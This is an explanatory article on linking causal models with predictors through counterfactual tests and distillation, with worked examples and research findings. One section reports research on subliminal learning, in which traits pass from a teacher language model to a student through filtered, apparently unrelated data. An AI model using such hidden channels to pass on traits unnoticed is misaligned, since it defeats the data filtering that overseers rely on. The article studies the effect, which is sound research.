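# Connecting causal explanations to predictive models: counterfactual tests and distillation

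## What explanatory and predictive models are, and how they can be connected

A predictive model, or predictor, is a model meant to predict an output accurately from an input, such as stroke risk from a medical record or selling price from a description of a house. *To Explain or to Predict?* (Shmueli, 2010) applies the term to any method that produces predictions, so it covers both a two-line formula and a neural network with billions of parameters.

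An explanatory causal model represents which variables cause which others, and so implies what would happen if someone changed one of them. A diagram with an arrow from smoking to lung cancer is a simple example. Such a model may or may not predict well. Its predictions can match a predictive model's on every recorded case but differ once someone intervenes in the system.

People want to connect explanatory and predictive models largely because modern predictors are opaque. *What Does Explainable AI Explain?* (Freiesleben, 2022) traces this opacity to how people make them. Engineers often choose a network's architecture by trial and error, and a learning algorithm then fits the parameters to data. Both steps aim at predictive performance, and nobody writes down rules for the network to follow. The resulting function predicts well but comes with no account of what its predictions depend on.

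### Structural causal models

The usual formal version of an explanatory causal model is the structural causal model. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) defines it as having four parts: background variables, whose values come from outside the model; the variables that the model accounts for; a function for each of these, which computes its value from its direct causes and some of the background variables; and a probability distribution over the background variables. Once the background values for an individual are fixed, the functions determine the values of all the other variables for that individual.

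Take an invented population in which half of the people smoke. Yellow fingers occur in 90% of smokers and 10% of others, and the risk of lung cancer is 20% for smokers and 2% for others. Let U₁, U₂ and U₃ be independent random numbers between 0 and 1, drawn afresh for each person. The structural causal model is then:

- Smokes ← 1 if U₁ < 0.5, otherwise 0
- Yellow ← 1 if U₂ < 0.1 + 0.8 × Smokes, otherwise 0
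- Cancer ← 1 if U₃ < 0.02 + 0.18 × Smokes, otherwise 0

The line for cancer omits finger colour, which amounts to claiming that finger colour has no effect on cancer.

Suppose an insurer builds a predictor from records that contain finger colour and cancer but not smoking. Nine in ten people with yellow fingers smoke, so their cancer risk is 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 2% = 18.2%. For people with clean fingers, it is 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 2% = 3.8%. A predictor whose only input is finger colour can do no better than output these two figures, which are the actual cancer rates in the two groups.

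An intervention, written do(X = x), sets a variable to a value from outside and cuts it off from its usual causes. Formally, the constant x replaces the equation for X, and every other equation stays the same. Painting everyone's fingers yellow is do(Yellow = 1). The cancer equation doesn't change, so the true risk across the population remains 11%, halfway between 20% and 2%, but the predictor's output becomes 18.2% for everybody. Scrubbing all fingers clean would lower the output to 3.8% for everybody and also leave the true risk at 11%. If an intervention stopped everyone from smoking, the true risk would fall to 2%, but the average output would fall only to about 5.2%, because one non-smoker in ten would still have yellow fingers and receive the higher figure.

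A counterfactual is a claim about what the outcome would have been in a particular case if some variable had been different. Suppose a smoker has developed cancer, and we want to know whether she would have developed it if she had not smoked. *Position* (Karimi, 2026), a paper on the causal basis of explainable AI, describes the usual three steps for computing this, called abduction, action and prediction. Abduction infers the background variables from what happened. She smokes and has cancer, so her U₃ is below 0.20. Action sets Smokes to 0. Prediction reruns the equations, and cancer now occurs only if U₃ is below 0.02. That is a tenth of the range below 0.20, so she would have had a 10% chance of developing cancer anyway.

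### Seeing, doing and imagining

Judea Pearl, the computer scientist whose work underlies this formalism, sorts causal questions into three levels: seeing (association, P(y | x)), doing (intervention, P(y | do(x))) and imagining (counterfactuals). Questions of association are about how observing X should change one's belief in Y. *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy*, a short note on the scheme, gives an everyday example of each level. Sales data are enough to show that a customer who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss, but not what would happen if the shop doubled the price of toothpaste, because customers would react to the new price. It is harder still to tell whether aspirin stopped a headache, since nobody can go back and withhold the pill from the same person.

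A model that can answer questions at one level of the causal hierarchy can also answer those at the levels below, but not necessarily those above. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that for almost all structural causal models, in a precise mathematical sense, data from one level do not determine the answers to questions at higher levels. Answering those questions requires causal knowledge from elsewhere, such as a diagram of which variables affect which. In their table of the hierarchy, they place supervised learning, which trains a predictor on labelled examples, at the level of seeing.

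The gap can be large enough to reverse a conclusion. In a worked example from Bareinboim and colleagues, 74% of the patients who took a drug survived, against 32% of those who did not. Yet only 25% would survive if everyone had to take the drug, and 40% would survive if nobody took it. This happens because a quarter of the patients are naturally resistant to the disease, and the drug helps them but harms the rest. Doctors prescribe it mainly for a symptom that only resistant patients show. A predictor trained on these records would correctly give treated patients better odds of survival, but a health official who therefore gave the drug to everyone would lower the overall survival rate.

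The difference between doing and imagining is easier to overlook. The smoking model could instead give each person two separate random numbers for cancer, one used if the person smokes and one used if not, with the same 20% and 2% thresholds. Every survey and experiment on this population would give the same results as before. But the smoker with cancer would now have had a 2% chance of developing it without smoking, instead of the 10% the original equations gave.

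Predictive models are in one respect easier to study than patients, because a user can run the same input through a network twice with a single feature changed. Karimi treats the network itself as a structural causal model. Its layers and outputs are the variables, while the features of the particular input and any randomness in the computation form the background. The equations of this model are all known, so anyone with the network can observe it, intervene on it and compute counterfactuals. But a human reader cannot understand the network from a list of billions of elementary operations.

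### Why a good predictor need not be a good explanation

Shmueli wrote for statisticians and the scientists who use their methods, and found that they routinely confused explanation with prediction. She reports a search of 1,072 papers from two leading information-systems journals. Of these, 52 made predictive claims, and only seven of those 52 did proper predictive modelling or testing. The common mistake was to assume that a model which fits a causal theory well must also predict well.

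In her account the aims differ in four ways. Someone who models to explain wants the fitted function to represent a causal one, whereas association is enough for prediction. The explainer constructs the function from theory; the forecaster often lets the data determine it. Explanatory work looks back, to test hypotheses that already exist, and predictive work looks forward to new cases. The last difference is a matter of arithmetic. For a numerical outcome and squared error, the expected prediction error is a sum of three terms:

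expected error = Var(Y) + Bias² + Var(f̂)

Var(Y) is the noise that would remain even with a perfect model. Bias is the systematic error from giving the model the wrong form. Var(f̂) is the error from estimating the model f̂ on a limited sample. Someone building a model to explain wants as little bias as possible, while a forecaster wants the smallest total error and will accept some bias if that reduces the variance by more.

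Shmueli shows that a false model can score better on this measure than the true one. Suppose that the outcome depends on x₁ and x₂, but a model leaves out x₂. This model is biased, but it has fewer coefficients to estimate. Its total error can therefore be lower than the true model's when the data are noisy, the effect of x₂ is weak, x₁ and x₂ are highly correlated, or the sample is small. Greater accuracy is therefore not enough to conclude that a model is truer.

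Her examples show how much the choices differ in practice. An explanatory study of 461 coin auctions on eBay left out the number of bidders, because the bidders' own choices determine it and including it would distort the causal estimates. Forecasters of a running auction use the number of bidders so far. In the contest that Netflix opened in 2006 for predicting film ratings, a leading team found it useful to know which films a user had rated, regardless of the score. Data on actors and directors did not improve the accuracy of the team's best models, though the team believed that these attributes explained some of users' behavior.

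Shmueli treats explanatory power and predictive accuracy as separate dimensions, so any model has some amount of each. Ptolemaic astronomy, for example, served navigators for centuries although its theory of the heavens was false. Prediction can also help explanation by exposing patterns that no theory yet covers and by giving a benchmark for how predictable an outcome is. Shmueli is writing about explaining the world, but she notes in passing that a neural network may shed no light on the causal mechanism "or even on *f*", the statistical function that links inputs to outcomes. Understanding the function a network has learned is a separate task from explaining the world.

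### Two targets of explanation

The insurer's predictor output 18.2% for a particular man because his fingers are yellow. Finger colour is its only input, and if his fingers had been clean, the output would have been 3.8%. His risk of cancer, however, depends on whether he smokes, not on the colour of his fingers. Explaining the predictor is therefore different from explaining the world, and a statement can be right about one and wrong about the other. For example, "the output is high because he smokes" sounds better than "the output is high because his fingers are yellow", but it is false as an account of what the output directly depends on. A faithful explanation correctly states what the model's output depends on, even if it sounds odd.

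The distinction owes much to Freiesleben's analysis of what explanations of machine learning explain. He classifies these explanations by whether they concern the model or the phenomenon, and by whether they are associative or causal. This gives four possible objects of explanation, and there is a figure for each in the invented population.

| Target | As people are: yellow against clean fingers | After an intervention: all painted yellow against all scrubbed clean |
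|---|---|---|
| The predictor's output | 18.2% against 3.8% | 18.2% against 3.8% |
| The actual cancer risk | 18.2% against 3.8% | 11% against 11% |

Because three of the four cells hold identical numbers, a reader can easily mistake a finding about the predictor for one about causes in the world. Freiesleben warns that a good explanation of one object may not explain another at all.

Mistaking an explanation of a predictor for an explanation of the world causes practical problems when people act on it. For example, a patient with a high predicted risk of stroke might learn that the prediction would have been low with a body-mass index of 27 instead of 33. This describes the predictor, and it is sound medical advice only if losing the weight would also lower the chance of a stroke. Freiesleben and his co-authors argue that recommendations to people affected by a prediction should improve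 the real outcome, because advice that changes only the output teaches them to game the predictor, as a smoker might by scrubbing his stained fingers before an insurer's examination. An auditor who wants to know whether the insurer uses finger colour, however, needs an explanation of the predictor itself. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, König and colleagues, 2022) says that scientists care about a model only as a way to learn about the phenomenon.

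Karimi separates the predictor from the causal model of the world in his notation, but connects them in his main claim, that access to the true structural causal model is both necessary and sufficient for accurate and complete explanations. Much of this follows from his definitions, since he counts an answer as accurate and complete when it matches the true model. He defends the result as an ideal to approximate. For questions about the predictor, the claim can hold only if the model includes the predictor's own equation. The three equations for smoking, fingers and cancer fully describe the invented population, but nobody could work out from them how the insurer's predictor uses its input.

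### Three routes of connection

AI safety researchers took an early interest in these problems, under separate headings. The Future of Life Institute's *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* (2017), which Richard Mallah wrote for one of the institute's conferences, has three relevant entries under oversight, none of which refers to the others. "Capability Distillation" means condensing the abilities of one system into a more compact or less capable one, at least to within some tolerance. "Interpretability of Blackboxes", in the monitoring branch of oversight, includes reports of how a decision would have differed had the inputs been different. "Causal Accounting", also under monitoring, addresses the tendency of automated explanations to report correlations. Mallah cautioned that separating these from causes may be impossible where a system's model of the world is too small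 or poorly structured.

One of the main ways to connect a predictor with an explanatory causal model is distillation, which trains a simpler model, the student, to reproduce the predictor's outputs. This is done in the hope that people will be able to understand the student even though they could not understand the predictor. A student of the insurer's predictor would reproduce the figures for yellow and clean fingers and contain nothing about smoking.

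Another way to connect the two kinds of model is to test the predictor with counterfactuals. A researcher works out what a proposed explanation implies for an altered case, runs that case through the predictor and checks whether the output matches. The explanation that cites smoking fails this test, because the output stays at 18.2% when the researcher changes the man's smoking habit but keeps his fingers yellow.

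Researchers can also match a causal model to the predictor's internal parts. Suppose the insurer replaces its two-figure rule with a network that takes photographs of hands as input. In one possible causal model, the network computes finger colour from the image and then computes risk from colour alone. To test this model, researchers can look for a part of the network's internal state that carries finger colour, overwrite it with the value it takes for a different photograph, and check whether the output changes as the causal model implies.

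## How distillation copies a predictor

Distillation in its present form began as a way to save computing power. Training many models on the same data and averaging their outputs can make almost any predictor more accurate, but such an ensemble can need too much computation to serve many users. In *Model Compression* (2006), Bucila, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil trained a single small neural network to reproduce an ensemble's outputs on unlabelled data. The small network often matched the ensemble's accuracy with about a thousandth of its parameters. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), Hinton, Vinyals and Dean credited this work as the forerunner of their own, generalised it and called the result distillation.

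### Soft targets and temperature

A neural network that sorts inputs into classes first computes a number for each class, called a logit. A function called the softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the logit for class i, and T is a setting called the temperature, which is normally 1. Raising T moves the probabilities closer together but keeps their order.

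Suppose that a teacher's logits for a photograph of a car are 6 for "car", 3 for "lorry" and 0 for "carrot".

| | Car | Lorry | Carrot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label in the training data | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Teacher's output at T = 1 | 0.950 | 0.047 | 0.002 |
| Teacher's output at T = 3 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |

Unlike the label, the teacher's probabilities, known as soft targets, show that this car looks more like a lorry than like a carrot. That information is already present at T = 1, where "lorry" is 20 times as probable as "carrot", but both probabilities are too small to affect the student's training much. At T = 3 the two wrong answers together have a third of the probability, so the student's loss is noticeably higher if it gets their probabilities wrong. The teacher might give "lorry" a much lower probability for a different car. Over many photographs, the student learns which cars resemble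 lorries, and so how the teacher is likely to treat cars in new photographs.

To distil a teacher, engineers run it at a raised temperature on a collection of inputs called the transfer set, which can be the teacher's own training data or unlabelled data. They train the student at the same temperature to match the resulting soft targets, then return the student to T = 1 for use. Where they know the correct labels, they can add a second term to the loss:

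loss = (1 − α) × T² × H(p, q at temperature T) + α × H(y, q at temperature 1)

H is the cross-entropy, H(p, q) = −Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ, which penalises the student's probabilities q for departing from a target. The target is the teacher's soft distribution p in the first term and the true label y in the second. Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results with a much smaller weight on the label term. This term helps because a small student usually can't match its teacher exactly, and it does better if its errors lean towards the right answer.

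The factor T² comes from the gradient, the quantity that determines how far each training step moves the student. Write vᵢ for the teacher's logits and zᵢ for the student's. The gradient of the soft-target cross-entropy with respect to zᵢ is (qᵢ − pᵢ)/T. When T is large compared with the logits, exp(x) is close to 1 + x. If each model's logits also average zero over the N classes, then qᵢ is approximately 1/N + zᵢ/(NT), and pᵢ is approximately 1/N + vᵢ/(NT). Subtracting gives:

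gradient ≈ (zᵢ − vᵢ) / (NT²)

The gradient therefore shrinks with the square of the temperature. Multiplying it by T² cancels this effect, so engineers can try different temperatures without changing the balance between soft targets and labels. Apart from the constant N, the result is the gradient of ½(zᵢ − vᵢ)². So at high temperature, distillation amounts to matching the teacher's logits by least squares, the method Hinton and colleagues attribute to Caruana's group.

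In the car example, the teacher's logits can be shifted to 3, 0 and −3, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged. The student's logits all start at zero. The table gives the direction and size of the first training step for each student logit, multiplied by T².

| Temperature | Car | Lorry | Carrot |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | +0.62 | −0.29 | −0.33 |
| T = 3 | +1.00 | −0.27 | −0.73 |
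| T = 10 | +1.03 | −0.10 | −0.94 |
| Limit of high T | +1 | 0 | −1 |

At T = 1 the student lowers its logits for "lorry" and "carrot" by nearly the same amount, although the teacher's logits for them are as far apart as those for "car" and "lorry". At T = 10 it mainly lowers the logit for "carrot". This extra detail is only sometimes worth copying. The teacher's training barely constrains very negative logits, so they may be mostly noise, but they may also hold useful information about how the teacher generalises.

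### The experiments of 2015

Hinton and colleagues began with MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. They trained a teacher with two hidden layers of 1,200 units on all 60,000 training images, using random shifts of the images and a technique called dropout to prevent overfitting. It made 67 errors on the 10,000 test images. A smaller network with two layers of 800 units, trained on the labels alone, made 146. When the smaller network also had to match the teacher's soft targets at T = 20, it made 74. The transfer set contained no shifted images, so the smaller network had learned from the soft targets some of what the teacher learned from the shifted images. The comparison slightly overstates the benefit of distillation, because the small network trained on labels alone had no protection against overfitting.

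The best temperature depended on the size of the student. With 300 or more units per layer, all temperatures above 8 gave similar results, while a student with only 30 units per layer did best at temperatures between 2.5 and 4. A student that small cannot copy everything, and seems to do better when it ignores the most negative logits.

Next, the researchers removed every 3 from the transfer set. The student made 206 errors, 133 of them on the 1,010 threes in the test set. Most of these errors occurred because the student's bias for the class "3", a constant added to that logit, was far too low. After the researchers raised it by 3.5, the student made 109 errors and classified 98.6% of the threes correctly, though it had never been trained on one. Its only source of information about threes was the probability that the teacher gave to "3" on images of other digits. When the transfer set contained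 only sevens and eights, the error rate was 47.3%, and it fell to 13.2% after a similar correction. The researchers chose both corrections to give the best score on the test set, so the corrected figures are somewhat optimistic.

The speech recognition experiment used a slightly outdated version of the network behind Android voice search. This network had about 85 million parameters and learned to classify short slices of sound, called frames, from about 2,000 hours of speech. The teacher was an ensemble of ten such networks, and the student was a single network of the same design.

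| System | Frames classified correctly | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Single network trained on labels | 58.9% | 10.9% |
| Ensemble of ten | 61.1% | 10.7% |
| Distilled single network | 60.8% | 10.7% |

The student kept more than 80% of the ensemble's gain in frame accuracy. The reduction in word errors was small, about 46 words on a test of 23,000. A further experiment gives stronger evidence for the value of soft targets. With only 3% of the training data, a network trained on labels classified 44.5% of frames correctly, while one trained on soft targets classified 57.0% correctly, close to the result from the full data. The soft targets came from a model trained on all the data, so they contained information about regularities that the small sample could not have supplied.

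### What the student acquires

Hinton and colleagues argue that people tend to identify a network's knowledge with its parameter values, which makes it hard to imagine moving that knowledge into a model of a different form. They propose thinking of the knowledge instead as "a learned mapping from input vectors to output vectors". In this sense, distillation extracts the teacher's knowledge if the student gives similar outputs, even if their parameters are completely different.

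Distillation helps people understand a predictor only when the student has a form they can follow, such as a short decision tree. The MNIST and speech students are no easier to read than their teachers. The MNIST student had about 1.3 million weights, compared with the teacher's 2.4 million, and the speech student was the same size as each member of its ensemble.

A student may match its teacher on the whole transfer set and still depend on different features. Suppose the insurer's files also record stained teeth, and every applicant in them has either both yellow fingers and stained teeth or neither. The insurer's predictor uses finger colour, but a student could use teeth instead and give the same output on every file. For a man who has scrubbed his fingers but not his teeth, the predictor would output 3.8% and the student 18.2%. Anyone who used this student to explain the predictor would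 name the wrong feature. In ordinary distillation, the only safeguard against this is a varied transfer set, although researchers can also train students on interventions.

### Students that disagree with their teachers

The insurer's student agreed with its teacher on the files used to train it. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) found in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* that in practice students often fail to do even that. They distinguished fidelity, how closely a student's outputs match its teacher's, from generalisation, how well the student predicts new data. They measured fidelity mainly by agreement, the share of inputs for which both models rank the same class first. They left the true labels out of training so that students were trained only to match their teacher.

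In the basic experiments, the student had the same architecture as the teacher, so it could match the teacher exactly if it had the same weights. The student nearly matched the teacher's predictions on an easy task. The researchers trained a small teacher network on only 200 MNIST images, which left it 84% to 86% accurate, and distilled it using the full training set and up to 700,000 further images of characters. The student agreed with the teacher on more than 99% of test images. The researchers then tried a deeper network, ResNet-56, on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Agreement on test images stayed below 80%, even after they added 50,000 synthetic images to the transfer set.

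These students could also be more accurate than their teachers, which is possible only because they failed to copy them exactly. Students trained on larger transfer sets agreed with their teachers more but were less accurate. When the teacher was an ensemble of three networks, agreement and accuracy rose together, because the student had more to gain from copying. But a wide gap between student and teacher remained. With an ensemble of five, the best of many variations on the training images brought agreement to only 86%. Part of that agreement isn't evidence of copying, because two accurate models agree whenever both are right. To account for this, Stanton and colleagues distilled other students from a separately trained teacher and compared them with the original teacher. These students often agreed with the original teacher nearly as well as its own students did.

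Several explanations for the student's imperfect agreement with the teacher failed. Doubling the student's depth raised agreement by only two or three percentage points. Results were similar with another architecture, a much larger image collection, and a set of film reviews. Using images that the teacher had not trained on improved agreement slightly.

The researchers concluded that students fail to match their teachers because of optimisation. A matching student exists, but training does not find it. A ResNet-20, a shallower network of the same family, agreed with a teacher of the same architecture on only 79% of the images used for distillation. Extending training from 300 passes through the data to 5,000 raised this to 83%. The researchers also started students from a mixture of the teacher's final weights and random ones. When the teacher's weights made up a quarter or less of the mixture,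 training ended in a poor solution. At 37.5%, agreement jumped to nearly 100%. Starting from the weights the teacher had before its own training made no difference, with 77.1% agreement on test images against 77.2% from a random start.

These figures matter more for explanation than the student's accuracy does. If a student and its teacher disagree on almost a quarter of inputs, a correct account of the student is at best an unreliable account of the teacher. High accuracy doesn't rule this out, because a student can predict the world better than its teacher and still be a poor copy.

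### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student can also acquire properties of its teacher that nobody meant to copy. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported this in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), which later appeared in *Nature*. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes their main experiment, in which a language model instructed to love owls produced sequences of numbers. The researchers filtered out anything that referred to the trait and trained a copy of the original model on the rest. The copy then showed a preference for owls. In a replication by Li, Ying and colleagues, reported in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026), a seven-billion-parameter model named the cat as its favourite animal in 3.1% of answers before training and in 91.1% after training on numbers from a teacher instructed to love cats. After training on numbers from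 a teacher with no such instruction, the figure was 2.9%.

Cloud and colleagues found no such transfer between models with different starting weights, and they offered a proof for the case where teacher and student share them. For squared error the core of the argument is short. Let the teacher's training move its weights from the common starting point θ₀ to θ₀ + Δ. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the copied outputs with respect to the weights. For a small Δ, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by approximately JΔ, and one training step of size η moves the student's weights by:

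η × JᵀJΔ

The inner product of this step with Δ is η‖JΔ‖², which is never negative. The student's first step therefore cannot lead away from the teacher's weights, whatever outputs it copies, and it leads partly towards them if the teacher's training changed those outputs. Since Δ improved the teacher at its task or gave it its trait, the student moves some way towards the same change. If the student and teacher start from different weights, their outputs differ for reasons unrelated to the teacher's training, and the argument no longer applies.

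The proof covers the student's first step near the shared starting point. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that this does not guarantee the result will hold throughout training. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tested whether it does. The networks had ten outputs for the ten digits and three more with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to classify digits. The student started from the same weights and learned only to match the teacher's three meaningless outputs on images of random noise. It still classified 55% of real digits correctly on average, compared with about 10% for guessing.

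The student's training steps pointed very slightly in the direction that improves digit recognition, but they did so 78% of the time. When the researchers removed that component from each step, accuracy fell to 10%. The student still matched the three outputs as well as before, and the two training curves look the same. Two students can therefore do equally well on the measure used in training when only one of them can read digits.

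In a similar experiment, Li and colleagues confirmed that the starting weights matter. The student reached 75.2% accuracy when it shared the teacher's starting weights and 9.5% when it did not. They also found that the transfer happens through the student's single hidden layer, which serves all the outputs. A student that could change only this layer reached 73.1%, while one with the layer frozen stayed at chance.

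Researchers disagree about when a trait passes from teacher to student in language models. Blank and colleagues found that the instruction shifts the teacher's internal activations mostly along a single direction, and that the student learns a similar shift. When they removed this direction from the teacher while it generated numbers, the trait almost stopped passing. They argue that different models represent the same concept by different directions, so traits do not pass between them. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) consider the effect fragile. LoRA reduces the computation needed for training by leaving the original weights unchanged and learning a small correction to them. In their experiments, the effect vanished when they trained all the weights, and it generally weakened or disappeared when the student's instructions at test time differed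 from those in training.

The latest results partly contradict both papers. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used small models whose training history they could control. They found transfer when they trained all the weights, and also between models with different starting weights. The table shows how often a student trained on a biased teacher's numbers ended with a stronger preference than any control student, and the typical size of the increase in those cases.

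| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median increase in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

With number data, transfer can occur without shared starting weights, but it is usually weak. The strongest transfer between different models often came after training so long that the student's general language ability had declined.

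Tang and colleagues also tried soft targets, where the teacher supplied its probabilities for every possible next word in text the student had written. Pairs of identical models had no consistent advantage over pairs of different ones. This may be partly because the signal was not well hidden. The teacher's probabilities cover the animal words even where the text never mentions an animal, and transfer dropped sharply when the researchers left those words out of the loss. Most of this work used models of 160 million parameters and preferences for animals, so it is unclear how far it applies to large models or more consequential traits.

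## Distilling a network into a model people can read

To use distillation for explanation, engineers restrict the student to a readable form, such as a decision tree or a weighted sum of a few features. A person can then see which features the student uses and treat that as a hypothesis about the teacher. Researchers call a student used this way a surrogate. *Explainable Deep Learning* (2020), a guide for newcomers, treats this kind of distillation as a class of explanation methods.

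### Growing a tree by querying the network

A decision tree classifies a case through a series of questions about its features. Each answer leads to another question or to a leaf, which gives the class. When an algorithm grows a tree from data, every question divides the examples, so the questions near the bottom depend on very few of them. Craven and Shavlik (1996), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, avoided this problem with an algorithm called TREPAN. A trained network can label any input, so TREPAN can generate as many examples as it needs at every point in the tree.

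The algorithm first replaces the labels in the training data with the network's outputs. It then repeatedly expands the leaf where the tree has the most fidelity to gain, which is the one with the highest value of:

reach × (1 − fidelity)

Reach is the estimated share of all cases that arrive at the leaf, and fidelity is the estimated share of those cases on which the tree agrees with the network. To choose a question for the leaf, TREPAN gathers at least 1,000 cases that fit all the answers on the path from the top of the tree. If the training data contain too few, it generates more by drawing each feature's value at random from that feature's distribution in the data, then uses the network to classify them. A question can concern one feature or take a form such as "do at least two of these three conditions hold?". TREPAN stops splitting a leaf once nearly all its cases belong to one class,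 and in the experiments trees were limited to 15 questions.

The random draws help with the insurer's problem, where the student could rely on stained teeth because they always accompanied yellow fingers in the files. TREPAN draws the two features separately, so half of its made-up applicants would have one mark without the other, and a tree that split on teeth would visibly disagree with the predictor on those applicants. But separate draws also produce people who could not exist, and the tree may use some of its splits to describe how the network treats them.

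Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four tasks and compared its trees with those that C4.5, a standard algorithm, grew directly from the data.

| Task | Network's accuracy | C4.5 tree's accuracy | TREPAN tree's accuracy | TREPAN tree's agreement with the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
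| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

The TREPAN trees were more accurate than C4.5's on every task, although the difference on promoters was not statistically significant. They also had fewer questions. On protein-coding DNA, TREPAN's tree had 10 and C4.5's had 155. The promoter tree matched the true labels more often than it matched the predictions of the network it was extracted from.

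More recent theory suggests that using the network's internal structure as well as its outputs can speed up the extraction. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) gives a polynomial-time algorithm that does this and is faster than any known method that learns trees from data or queries alone.

### What a fidelity score measures

Craven and Shavlik's measure of fidelity is the share of test cases on which the surrogate g and the predictor f give the same class:

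fidelity = (number of cases with g(x) = f(x)) / (number of cases)

For numerical outputs, a common choice is the share of the variation in the predictor's outputs that the surrogate reproduces:

R² = 1 − Σ(f(x) − g(x))² / Σ(f(x) − f̄)²

Here f̄ is the predictor's average output. R² is 1 if the surrogate copies the predictor perfectly and 0 if it always outputs f̄.

Both measures are averages, so they can hide failures concentrated in one group. Suppose an insurer tests a surrogate on 1,000 applicants and finds that it agrees with the predictor on 950, a fidelity of 95%. Sixty of the applicants are over 80, and all 50 disagreements fall among them. Fidelity for the over-80s is then only 10 out of 60, or 17%. For most of them, an explanation based on the surrogate would describe a decision that the predictor did not make.

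Errors can easily cluster like this. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (Yao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes how the largest group in a dataset dominates a single model fitted to everyone, at the expense of minorities. In the example, the over-80s make up 6% of the cases, so a simple surrogate can fit them badly with little loss of overall fidelity. Reporting fidelity separately for each group would expose the problem, if the auditor knows which groups to check.

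### A tree that takes the network's place

In an ordinary tree, each question has a definite answer, so a tiny change in a question can send a case down a different branch. That makes such trees hard to train by the gradual adjustments used for neural networks. Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, replaced each question with a probability of taking the right-hand branch:

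p = σ(β(x·w + b))

The weights w, known as a filter, determine how much each part of the input x counts for or against going right. The constant b shifts the balance, β sharpens the choice, and σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. Each leaf holds a fixed set of class probabilities. Training adjusts all the filters and leaves together, using targets that combine the network's soft outputs with the true labels.

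The tree classifies an image using the leaf that the image is most likely to reach. The explanation is the list of filters along the path to that leaf, with the direction taken at each. Averaging over all the leaves would be slightly more accurate, but in a tree of depth eight the explanation would involve 255 filters instead of eight. A person can view each filter as a picture. In a small tree trained on MNIST digits, one filter near the bottom separates threes from eights by responding to the two places where extra strokes would turn a 3 into an 8.

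On MNIST, a tree of depth eight reached 94.45% accuracy when trained on labels alone and 96.76% when also trained on the network's predictions. The network itself reached 99.21%, so distillation closed about half the gap. On a set of measurements of printed letters, distillation raised the tree's accuracy from 78.0% to 81.0%, still far below the teacher ensemble's 95.9%.

Frosst and Hinton propose using the tree in place of the network. The path through the tree is then a faithful explanation of each decision, because the tree makes the decision, but the tree is less accurate than the network. The same path is much weaker evidence of how the network decides. Given their accuracies, the two models must disagree on at least 2.45% of the test digits, and even where they agree, the tree may reach the answer in a different way.

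### Explaining one prediction at a time

A surrogate can be simpler if it only has to describe the predictor near a single case. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, explains one prediction of any classifier. For a text, it deletes words at random to produce many altered versions and records the classifier's output on each. It then fits a weighted sum g of a few words to those outputs by minimising:

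Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

The sum runs over the altered versions z. The weight π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²) shrinks as the distance D from the original text x grows, and a larger width σ makes it shrink more slowly. The explanation consists of the words with the largest coefficients in g. For images, LIME greys out patches instead of deleting words.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a weighted sum may fail if the classifier is strongly non-linear even near the case. In an invented example, a classifier gives the review "not bad" an 80% chance of being positive. It gives "bad" 10%, "not" 40% and an empty review 50%. If all four versions count equally, the best-fitting sum is 30%, plus 30 points for "not" and nothing for "bad". LIME would therefore report that "bad" has no influence, yet deleting it from "not bad" cuts the output from 80% to 40%. The sum misses this because "bad" has the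 opposite effect on an empty review, where adding it cuts the output from 50% to 10%, and the two effects cancel. The sum is off by 20 points on every version. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring this error and showing it to the user. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) adds that fitting LIME introduces its own uncertainties.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on classifiers simple enough that they knew which words mattered, at most ten per review. LIME recovered more than 90% of those words on average. They also trained a deliberately bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed 27 people ten of its predictions, first without explanations and then with them. The number who trusted the classifier fell from ten to three, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. The study shows that a local surrogate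 can expose a gross error that people might otherwise miss, though subtler errors would be a harder test.

### Comparing a risk score with real outcomes

TREPAN and LIME both need to run new cases through the predictor. Outsiders who audit a commercial risk score often can't do this, and may have only a file of past cases with each person's score and what happened afterwards. *Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2017) describes an audit for this situation that trains two readable models of the same type. One, the mimic, learns to reproduce the scores, and the other learns to predict the real outcomes. If the mimic gives a feature more weight than the outcome model does, the score may overstate that feature's importance.

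The comparison only works if the two models have a form in which features can be compared one by one. Tan and colleagues used additive models:

output = h₀ + Σ hᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ hᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

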